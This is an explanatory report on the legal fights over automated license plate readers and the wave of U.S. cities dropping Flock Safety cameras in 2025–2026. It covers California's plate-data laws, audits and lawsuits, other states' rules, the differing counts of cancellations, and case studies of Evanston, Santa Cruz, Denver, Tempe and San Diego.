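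Residents sued under the law before the attorney general did. In 2022 the Marin County sheriff settled a suit that residents brought with the ACLU, agreeing to stop sharing plate data with federal and out-of-state agencies. Attorney General Bonta brought the state's first enforcement suit in October 2025, against El Cajon, a city near San Diego that had continued to share plate data with police in other states. He asked a court to order the city to stop, and the city disputed his reading of the law.

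The requirement that a defendant acted "knowingly" could protect agencies that didn't understand their own settings. It also gives departments a reason not to check their audit logs, since a department that never checks can more easily say it did not know.

Private plaintiffs have since brought more ambitious suits. A proposed class action filed in December 2025 accuses San Francisco police of unlawfully sharing data from nearly 500 Flock cameras, according to Bloomberg Tax's *San Francisco Sued Over License Plate Cameras, Data Sharing* (2025). Daniel Javorsky and Anthony Mayor sued Flock itself in state court under SB 34, in a *Complaint for Damages* (2026). By April the case had moved to federal court and had ten named plaintiffs, according to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

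If a court awarded the minimum of $2,500 to each driver in a class of 100,000, Flock would owe $250 million. The plaintiffs would first have to show that the company knowingly broke the law and that drivers suffered harm the law recognizes.

SB 54 sets no fine. The attorney general or residents can ask a court to enforce it, but an individual officer who breaks it faces mainly discipline at work. The Los Angeles ordinance also binds the city's own staff, so enforcement depends first on the officials who supervise them. This helps explain why the LAPD wanted civil penalties in its contract with Flock.

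### The 2020 state audit

The LAPD's record suggests that a department can easily ignore SB 34. In 2020, more than four years after the law passed, the California State Auditor found that the LAPD had no policy on plate readers. The other three agencies in the audit had policies, but none met the law's requirements.

Techwire reported that the LAPD had accumulated more than 320 million plate images. Only 400,000 of them, or about one in 800, had matched a hot list. The department kept all the images for at least five years, including those without a match. It had installed the search software on all staff computers, including those used by untrained staff. The auditor called it the "most lax" of the four agencies in granting access.

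Chief Michel Moore replied that the department's everyday procedures already accounted for privacy and promised a written policy by April 2020. The auditor had no power to fine the department.

The auditor also told the LAPD to write data safeguards into its contracts with plate reader companies. The department's 2022 contract with Motorola included them, but its 2023 agreement with Flock did not. In July 2026 the inspector general made much the same recommendation and noted that the state had made it six years earlier. The inspector general also noted that the Axon contract does not specifically address California's plate reader laws.

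The Police Commission's new approval rule gives the advice more force because the Commission can now refuse a contract, whereas the state auditor left the department to carry out its own improvements.

### The lawsuit over the LAPD's agreements

In a public records suit filed in May 2026, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition accuses the city of illegally concealing the extent of its dealings with Flock. The coalition does not ask the court to decide whether the cameras are constitutional.

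The coalition claims that the LAPD withheld documents to avoid scrutiny before the main agreement expired in July, FOX 11 reported. The one expired document the coalition had received could hardly cover dealings going back at least seven years. The department declined to comment on the litigation.

The inspector general's July report included the 2023 and 2025 agreements, so the coalition now has at least part of what it requested. The remaining records are still relevant after the expiry because the request also covers past agreements. If the coalition wins, a judge can order the city to release the records and pay the coalition's legal fees, but can't order the LAPD to turn off a camera or delete a plate read.

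### Other states

California is strict about who can receive plate data and lenient about how long police keep it. Other states have made different choices:

| State | Retention | Sharing | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No general limit | California public agencies only | Suits by people harmed, for at least $2,500; suits by the attorney general |
| Illinois | No limit in its 2024 plate data law | Not for investigations of immigration status or lawful abortions | Audits by the secretary of state, who can refer cases to the attorney general |
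| Virginia | 21 days | Mainly Virginia police | Deliberate misuse is a misdemeanor, with up to a year in jail |
| New Hampshire | Three minutes, unless the read produces an alert | Almost nothing to share | Depends on police deleting the reads |

Illinois regulates the purpose of a search. Police there can share license plate reads with an out-of-state agency only if that agency first promises in writing not to use them for purposes Illinois forbids. This allows more cooperation on ordinary crimes than California's law does, but it relies on the other agency's honesty. Violations are also harder to prove, because an audit like the Illinois secretary of state's can more easily establish who had access than why they searched.

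Virginia's law took effect in July 2025, while the Norfolk suit was under way. It shortened the time police can keep license plate data, which may have made the constitutional challenge harder to win.

New Hampshire's rule comes closest to separating alerts from searches. It lets police learn that a stolen car has just passed a camera, but not look up where other drivers went last week.

A 2016 Oklahoma law let authorities use cameras to find uninsured drivers, according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Surveillance Cameras and Warrantless Searches*. In September 2024, a county court threw out plate reader evidence because state law did not allow police to use the cameras as they had, according to the House's *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court* (2024). The driver did not have to show that the search was unconstitutional.

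State constitutions can also protect more than the Fourth Amendment does. *Flock Camera Systems May Face a Constitutional Reckoning* (Harper, 2026) describes a suit seeking to apply the Kansas Constitution to Wichita's cameras. In Washington state, however, an appeals court ruled in January 2026 that photographing a plate on a public road was not a search under either the state or the federal constitution, according to Flock Safety's *Washington Court of Appeals Upholds Automated License Plate Readers as Constitutional* (2026).

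In August 2026, Florida transportation officials gave local police 30 days to remove plate readers from land along state highways, citing privacy, misuse and the technology's rapid growth, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Flock cameras must be pulled from Florida state roads within 30 days* (2026). The order covers readers from any company. It relies on the state's control over its own land rather than a new statute, so it doesn't apply to cameras on city streets or limit how police use the plate data they already have.

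Federal privacy law does little to protect drivers. The Driver's Privacy Protection Act of 1994 restricts who can get an owner's name and address from state motor vehicle records, but it has a broad exception for police. It also does not cover a camera's record of where a car has been.

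## How many communities have dropped Flock, and what did they do next?

About 280 American cities, towns and counties canceled license plate reader contracts or decided not to renew them between January 2025 and October 22, 2026. Nearly all the contracts were with Flock. Many of these communities gave up plate readers altogether. The total does not include some other communities, such as Denver, that left Flock and bought cameras from another company.

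### Why the counts differ

The latest count comes from the Institute for Justice (2026), the law firm behind the Norfolk suit. Its database has 284 entries, though Newburgh, New York, and Newport, Kentucky, each have two. The firm counts contracts with any plate reader company, not just Flock. It leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched providers, so it excludes Dayton and Los Angeles.

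Earlier totals were much smaller. In February 2026, NPR found at least 30 places that had left Flock, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). Biometric Update compared figures from the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal and DeFlock, an activist project that maps plate readers, while Curl (2026) gave the ACLU's figure in *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide*. The longest record, the *Flock Termination Tracker* kept by the Oakland anti-surveillance group Secure Justice, had reached 214 by late August, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026).

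| Who counted, and when | Total | Period | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPR, February 2026 | At least 30 | Since the start of 2025 | Canceled contracts and deactivated cameras |
| Financial Times, March 2026 | 53 cities in 20 states | 38 in the previous six months | Deactivated or rejected cameras |
| Wall Street Journal, by July 2026 | About 50 | Since early 2025 | Canceled contracts and rejected proposals, in cities and counties |
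| DeFlock, by July 2026 | 68 | Since August 2021 | Canceled contracts, deactivated cameras and local bans |
| ACLU, July 2026 | More than 55 | Past year | Ended contracts |
| Secure Justice, August 2026 | 214 | Since 2021 | Terminations, suspensions and nonrenewals, including by sheriffs and institutions |
| Institute for Justice, October 2026 | 284 | Since the start of 2025 | Canceled or unrenewed contracts with any plate reader company |

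The Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal got similar numbers but counted different things. The Journal's total would include a county that turned down a proposal for its first cameras, but the Financial Times counted only cities.

DeFlock's total seemed to fall in August. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) reported at least 100 cities on August 21, and *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reported more than 90 a week later. The first figure included contracts with companies similar to Flock, which probably explains the difference. A figure of more than 80 that circulated in July may also have come from DeFlock, since it falls between the group's 68 and its later totals.

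The Institute for Justice's total grew quickly, but some of that growth came from adding older cases. In September, The Signal's *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (2026) put the total at more than 100. By late October, the database had more than 80 entries dated August alone.

The dates also suggest that the pace slowed. The database has more than 80 entries for each of August and September, or almost three a day. It has 30 for the first three weeks of October, or fewer than 1.5 a day, though that figure could rise as the firm learns of more cancellations.

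One decision can also produce several entries. Five agencies around Fond du Lac, Wisconsin, jointly announced that they were leaving Flock after learning that other states had received their data, and the database counts each one separately. Milwaukee County has an entry because its board voted to remove Flock cameras from county parks.

### What it means to drop Flock

Early termination is the most common outcome in the Institute for Justice database. A city that ends its contract early usually has to give notice. Midland, Texas, gave Flock 60 days' notice, and Manvel, Texas, gave 30.

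A city can also let its contract run out, which may take much longer because the cameras can keep working until the last day. Richmond, Virginia, announced in October 2026 that it would not renew a contract that runs until July 2027. Manitowoc, Wisconsin, also has a contract that expires in 2027, but it had all its cameras deactivated in September. Some contracts renew automatically unless the council cancels them. Legislators in Tompkins County, New York, voted 12–1 to cancel theirs before it renewed.

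Local governing bodies sometimes cut off the money instead, as the Dane County, Wisconsin, board did in a 32–1 vote. Other communities canceled before their cameras were running. Hillsborough, North Carolina, canceled during installation because its contract could have let Flock give data to any government or third party if the company had a "good faith belief" that it needed to.

A rejection means a community turned down a proposal and may never have had a contract. A deactivation stops the cameras but may leave the contract in place, as in Dayton, where workers covered the cameras with trash bags. Los Angeles fits none of these categories neatly because its agreement expired while the two sides were still negotiating.

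For drivers, when the cameras stop recording matters more than when the city votes. Cameras in Richmond could still photograph a driver's car for nine months after the mayor's announcement. Dayton's cameras stopped recording without a cancellation.

### How much of Flock's business is leaving?

Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products. The 284 entries are less than 6 percent of that number, and some are for places that never switched on a camera. Still, that is many customers to lose in under two years, and most left within three months.

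Flock spokesperson Courtney Terlecki said in August that new city partnerships had outpaced "nonrenewals" by about ten to one in 2026, but the company did not say how many new customers it had. Secure Justice had counted 165 departures that year, so the ratio would imply about 1,650 new communities, a third of all those Flock said it served. Flock was more likely counting fewer losses, perhaps by excluding contracts that cities ended early.

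Flock may well have been growing in August despite the cancellations, but Terlecki spoke before the September and October departures. By December, the company had announced it was cutting 28 percent of its staff after growth fell short of expectations.

Each community also counts once, regardless of how many cameras it has. Santa Cruz, California, had eight Flock cameras. El Paso, Texas, had 150, and DeFlock's map shows more than 550 in San Diego, according to Common Dreams.

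Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, argues that cancellations also make the network less useful to the remaining police departments by leaving them fewer places to search. This has already influenced at least one decision. Richmond's mayor called the system "less useful" because other local governments had stopped using it. Officials in neighboring Henrico County voted the same month to end their contract early.

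Flock cameras can remain in a city after it cancels its contract. Asheville, North Carolina, ended its contract in August, but other municipalities still have cameras inside the city limits. The city of Newburgh, New York, dropped Flock while the neighboring town of Newburgh kept it, so a car driven from the city into the town could be back on Flock's network within minutes.

### Why so many left in 2026

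Many of the communities that dropped Flock early did so over federal access to its data. Evanston and Oak Park, Illinois, left in 2025 after the state investigated Flock's data sharing. Lynnwood, Washington, and South Tucson, Arizona, cited federal access when they canceled in February 2026.

That month, Amazon's doorbell company, Ring, ran a Super Bowl advertisement about using neighbors' cameras to find a lost dog. Many viewers found it creepy. Flock had nothing to do with the advertisement, and a planned connection between its software and Ring's never went live. Gioino (2026), in *Cities join Amazon in cutting ties with license-plate reader Flock*, nevertheless connected the public reaction with cities' decisions to leave. The reaction may have encouraged some later cancellations, but Flagstaff, Eugene and Santa Cruz, three of the cities in the article, had all made their decisions by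 mid-January, before the advertisement ran.

The sharpest increase came in August, when Secure Justice counted 90 departures, about four times as many as in July. The Washington Post had just published its investigation of officers who misused plate readers. Some communities then cited misuse elsewhere, including Sterling, Illinois, which ended its contract because of "growing misuse nationwide," according to the database. Chandler, Arizona, left after an audit found misuse in its own system.

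Some communities dropped Flock after their states acted against plate readers. On August 28, Texas Governor Greg Abbott barred state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras. Shortly afterward, the Texas Tribune reported that one agency had used $30 million from a tax on car insurance to pay for them, according to Smalley (2026), in *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*. Hewitt, a city near Waco, cited the loss of state funding when it left. In Florida, four counties around Tallahassee dropped their contracts after the state ordered plate readers off its highways.

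Some sheriffs and councils dropped the cameras because they considered them poor value. Salida, Colorado, cited a lack of results. Officials in Itasca County, Minnesota, called the contract "easy money to cut," and the sheriff in Jerome County, Idaho, put the savings toward deputies' pay.

Vandalism also played a part. NPR's review of local news found damaged Flock cameras in at least 36 states. In St. Louis County, Minnesota, thieves took half the county's cameras, and the sheriff decided not to renew the contract.

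The database gives only a sentence or so on each place, so it is hard to say how often each reason was decisive. The most common explanation is that residents objected, which could mean they distrusted Flock, opposed plate readers from any company, or both. Sedona, Arizona, and Bolivar, Missouri, made the second objection explicit by banning all plate readers when they dropped Flock.

### Evanston had trouble getting the cameras removed

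Evanston, a suburb of Chicago, first signed with Flock in 2022. In 2024 it approved a renewal that was supposed to last through 2029 and covered 18 fixed cameras and one mobile one. Police said the system had helped them investigate stolen cars, hit-and-runs and a homicide in 2023.

In June 2025, reporters found that at least seven agencies outside Illinois had run immigration-related searches that could include Evanston's cameras. The state audit then found that Customs and Border Protection had access to cameras on Illinois roads. Evanston's recently tightened rules barred the city from sharing its databases with federal immigration agencies, and required anyone else to certify that the data would not be used for civil immigration enforcement.

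On August 26, 2025, Evanston deactivated all 19 cameras and gave Flock 30 days' notice. Cameras began coming down, but residents then noticed that some were back up. City officials said Flock had reinstalled them without permission. On September 18, the city ordered the company to stop.

Flock said the reinstalled cameras were inactive and promised to remove them while the two sides discussed the contract. The last two stayed up until March 2026, almost six months after the termination took effect. They came down after a local news organization asked Flock why they were still there.

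If the cameras were inactive, as Flock said, they were not recording anyone, but a resident who saw one back on its pole could not tell whether it was on. Even after ending the program, the city could not stop Flock from putting the cameras back. Other communities have since avoided some of this uncertainty by covering their cameras as soon as they voted. Oconomowoc, Wisconsin, and Union Township, Ohio, decided to bag theirs until the cameras came down.

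### Santa Cruz left after Flock had made changes

Police across the country had access to data from Santa Cruz and other California cities without city officials' knowledge. Santa Cruz said in a statement to Fortune that Flock had acknowledged that its system's design violated two state laws, SB 34 and SB 54.

Flock told the city it had fixed the problem. It had turned off the national search tool for California agencies and stopped them from setting up individual data sharing with agencies in other states. It had also added filters to block searches containing terms such as "ICE," "Border Patrol" and "immigration."

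City Councilmember Susie O'Hara was not satisfied with the new limits on sharing across state lines. City audits had found what looked like immigration-related searches by police elsewhere in California, which the limits would not stop. Flock later required officers to choose an offense from a menu, but O'Hara worried that an officer helping ICE would pick a more "palatable" one.

On January 7, 2026, an ICE agent in Minneapolis killed Renee Macklin Good. O'Hara told NPR that the killing strengthened her view that Santa Cruz should have no part in a system that could help the federal immigration crackdown. The council voted 6–1 on January 13 to end the contract, less than two years after it began.

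Flock's changes addressed the way outside agencies had reached Santa Cruz's data. They did less to address O'Hara's broader concern that the city relied on other police departments to be honest about why they were searching. She also objected to Flock itself, saying she was "very dissatisfied with a multibillion dollar company continuing to make mistakes."

### Denver changed companies, and Tempe did not

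Denver let its Flock contract expire at the end of March 2026, after the ACLU of Colorado reported searches of the city's data for ICE. The city council voted 7–6 for a replacement system of 50 Axon cameras that keeps plate reads for 21 days.

Three weeks was shorter than Flock's default retention period of 30 days at the time, but it is three times the seven days Flock has offered new police customers since August. At the rate Norfolk's cameras photographed Lee Schmidt's car, a three-week archive would hold about 75 records of it.

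Denver's new contract replaces Flock with Axon, which matters to anyone who objects to Flock's undisclosed federal pilots or its national network. The cameras still record drivers' movements, however. Denver would also need to control who can search Axon's system, because an officer can look up a plate for ICE with any company's software. Privacy experts told NPR that Flock's competitors were no better (Diaz, 2026, *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening*).

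Other Colorado cities decided differently. In September, the council in Englewood, just south of Denver, voted unanimously to cancel its Flock contract and rejected a proposal to replace the cameras with Axon's. Arvada, another suburb, announced in October that it would stop using plate readers.

Tempe first tried to keep its cameras with more safeguards. In August 2026, it cut off automatic data sharing with other police agencies and opened a website where residents could see how police used the system. Later that month, it turned off all 33 of its plate readers and said it would not hire another company (Centers, 2026, *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay*). The Flock contract was worth $80,000.

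Monthly audits in Tempe had found no misuse, and Mayor Corey Woods said the cameras had helped police do their jobs, but he decided that "the risk of misuse is too great." Councilmember Bobby Nichols said the city should use such technology only if it was "a narrowly tailored solution to a compelling government interest." Courts apply a similar test to laws that restrict fundamental rights, and it is much stricter than the standard most judges have applied to plate readers.

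Tempe's objection would also have applied to the same kind of camera from Axon, because it didn't depend on anything Flock did there. A clean audit was not enough because Woods worried about what officers might do later. Flock replied that without the cameras, cases would take longer to solve and victims might wait longer for justice.

Cave Creek, a small town north of Phoenix, canceled three hours after Tempe. Someone had stolen one of its cameras from an intersection, and town crews had taken down the others for safekeeping. But the town objected mainly to the network, because officials concluded that they could not guarantee residents' privacy once other agencies could search data collected in Cave Creek.

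### San Diego changed its mind

San Diego reviews its surveillance technology every year, and the city council can withdraw permission for any of it. In December 2025 the council allowed police to keep using Flock's plate readers.

Support weakened during 2026 as residents kept objecting. In October, Councilmember Stephen Whitburn withdrew his support, and a council committee voted to end the contract. Then the council learned that the police department had used plate readers to track one of its own officers and a domestic violence victim. Internal affairs was investigating an allegation that the officer was in an inappropriate relationship with the victim.

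NBC 7 San Diego's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) reported in one passage that an officer may have misused the cameras to track the victim. But most of the article, including the department's explanation, describes investigators tracking both the victim and the officer.

The department did not consider the searches misuse. It said its policy allowed plate reader searches to investigate specific allegations of officer misconduct, and that internal affairs had used them in six such investigations. Police in Albany, Georgia, treated their former officers' searches as possible crimes. San Diego's searches raised the question of whether the rules were too loose. The LAPD's policy also permits searches for administrative investigations.

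Councilmember Raul Campillo said the searches were inappropriate and that they called "the entire program into question." He wanted the department to suspend the cameras and audit how it had used them. Campillo, Whitburn and Marni von Wilpert had voted for the technology in 2025. Their switch gave opponents enough votes to override a veto, and Mayor Todd Gloria said he would not issue one.

Council President Joe LaCava moved the annual review up from December. On November 16, after several hours of public comment, almost all of it critical, the council voted unanimously to end the police department's authorization to use Flock's plate readers. It also voted 5–2 to withdraw permission for the city's smart streetlights, but renewed permission for dozens of other police technologies.

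A scheduled yearly vote made this reversal easier because opponents did not have to wait for a contract to expire, and the three members who had changed their minds had a formal occasion to say so. The vote came too late to be included in the Institute for Justice's October total.

### How the five exits compare

The city councils in Santa Cruz and San Diego ended programs they had earlier allowed. Denver's close vote was over what should come after Flock.

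| City | What prompted the decision | How the program ended | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evanston | Immigration-related searches and federal access | City gave 30 days' notice in August 2025, and the last cameras came down in March 2026 | No other plate readers |
| Santa Cruz | Out-of-state searches and distrust of Flock | Council voted 6–1 in January 2026 to terminate | No other plate readers |
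| Denver | Expiring contract, amid concern over searches for ICE | Contract expired in March 2026 | 50 Axon cameras |
| Tempe | Risk of future misuse | City turned off the cameras in August 2026 | No plans for another company |
| San Diego | Police tracking of an officer and a domestic violence victim | Council unanimously withdrew authorization in November 2026 | No other plate readers authorized |

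Immigration was the main issue in Evanston and Santa Cruz, while the two cities that decided last were more worried about misuse by police. Nationally, too, misuse became a more common reason for dropping Flock after the Post's investigation. But five cities are too few to show that one concern replaced the other, and residents often raised both.

What happens to stored data depends mainly on the retention period. In Tempe, reads are deleted on schedule unless police need them for an open case, so most should be gone soon after the cameras stop. If Evanston used Flock's 30-day default, its last reads would have expired at about the time its notice period ended. Los Angeles has a bigger problem because Flock stored its reads for five years.

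A city can also ask for earlier deletion. The town council in South Windsor, Connecticut, voted in October to remove its cameras and purge their data. Purging the data would prevent future searches of it, but outside agencies could still have the results of earlier searches.

### Cities that kept their cameras

Some cities debated the cameras and kept them for public safety reasons, NPR reported. In San Francisco, for example, the police kept the cameras after the May 2026 audit found improper searches, but cut off the two organizations involved. City leaders credit the cameras with helping to reduce car crime.

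San Francisco's response makes sense if the problem was two partners that did not follow state law. It is less convincing to someone like O'Hara, because the city still relies on every other California agency that has access to run searches only for lawful reasons. San Francisco also had more to lose than Santa Cruz, because it had hundreds of cameras and a large drop in car crime that its leaders wanted to protect.

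Atlanta, where Flock has its headquarters, also began with a review. On August 17, Mayor Andre Dickens ordered officials to spend 30 days examining how police used the cameras. The order followed a series of abuse cases, including those of eight officers in DeKalb County, which covers part of Atlanta. A memo to the city council described the aim as "corrective action and policy strengthening," which suggests the city meant to fix the program and keep it.

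Police in Flagstaff, Arizona, tried something similar in late 2025 and failed. They withdrew the city's 36 cameras from Flock's state and national search networks, shared data with only two local agencies, and cut the retention period from 30 days to 14. These limits were stricter than Flock's default settings. The deputy chief told the council the technology was valuable and had worked.

But most residents who spoke at the December meeting opposed the cameras. Several mentioned the Texas search for a woman who had had an abortion, though it had nothing to do with how Flagstaff police used the system. Mayor Becky Daggett had hoped tighter rules would be enough, but she concluded that the community had lost trust in Flock, and the council voted unanimously to drop it.

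The new limits would have protected Flagstaff's drivers from many outside searches. But they came after residents had lost confidence, and people had to trust the same company and police department to keep the limits in place. Barnstable, Massachusetts, made a similar decision in September 2026, when its council voted 7–3 to drop Flock because new safeguards still "fell short."

### Opposition on the left and the right

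Several of the communities that dropped Flock early, including Santa Cruz, Eugene and Cambridge, Massachusetts, were liberal college towns, according to NPR. Many of their residents feared that the cameras would help the Trump administration deport people. By the summer of 2026, conservative communities were dropping Flock too, often giving different reasons.

In Hood County, Texas, commissioners voted in August to remove the cameras. Constable John Shirley said he would cover them in the meantime and wrote that "permanent, warrantless tracking doesn't belong in a free society." Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said a family's drive to a highway store was "none of the government's damn business." Both men objected to the government recording where ordinary people drive, and neither mentioned immigration in these remarks. The ACLU and the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law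 firm, also oppose this kind of recording.

The two Arizona decisions on August 26 show how close the political left and right had become on Flock. About 63 percent of Tempe's voters support Democrats, while Cave Creek leans Republican. Jay Stanley of the ACLU told NPR that opposition was coming from the left, from centrists and from supporters of President Trump, and that he had seen nothing like it in more than 20 years as a privacy advocate.

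In September 2025, Flock's chief executive, Langley, called DeFlock "terroristic." Its founder, Will Freeman, said it had only made a website showing where the cameras were. The next month, Langley told customers by email that activists who wanted to "defund the police" and "normalize lawlessness" were attacking Flock and its police partners.

This did not persuade Jim Williams, the police chief in Staunton, Virginia. He wrote back that the people raising concerns in Staunton were local citizens and that their questions were "democracy in action." Days later, the city published the exchange and announced it was ending its contract. Langley's description of the critics may have hurt Flock more in Staunton than the critics did, since it turned a customer's police chief against the company's argument.

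Flock also drew scrutiny from both the right and the left in Washington on the day Tempe and Cave Creek dropped it. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into how Flock collects, keeps and shares data, and gave the company until September 8 to hand over documents. Flock said it would cooperate. Hours later, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who usually votes with Democrats, promised to introduce a bill against Flock and mass surveillance using AI.

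Flock's opponents do not always agree on what should happen after it is dropped. Florida's highway order applies to plate readers from every company, while Abbott's order in Texas stopped state funding for Flock's. Denver's council split almost evenly over whether to buy from Axon, and opponents of a small Axon pilot in Los Angeles got nine of the ten votes they needed.
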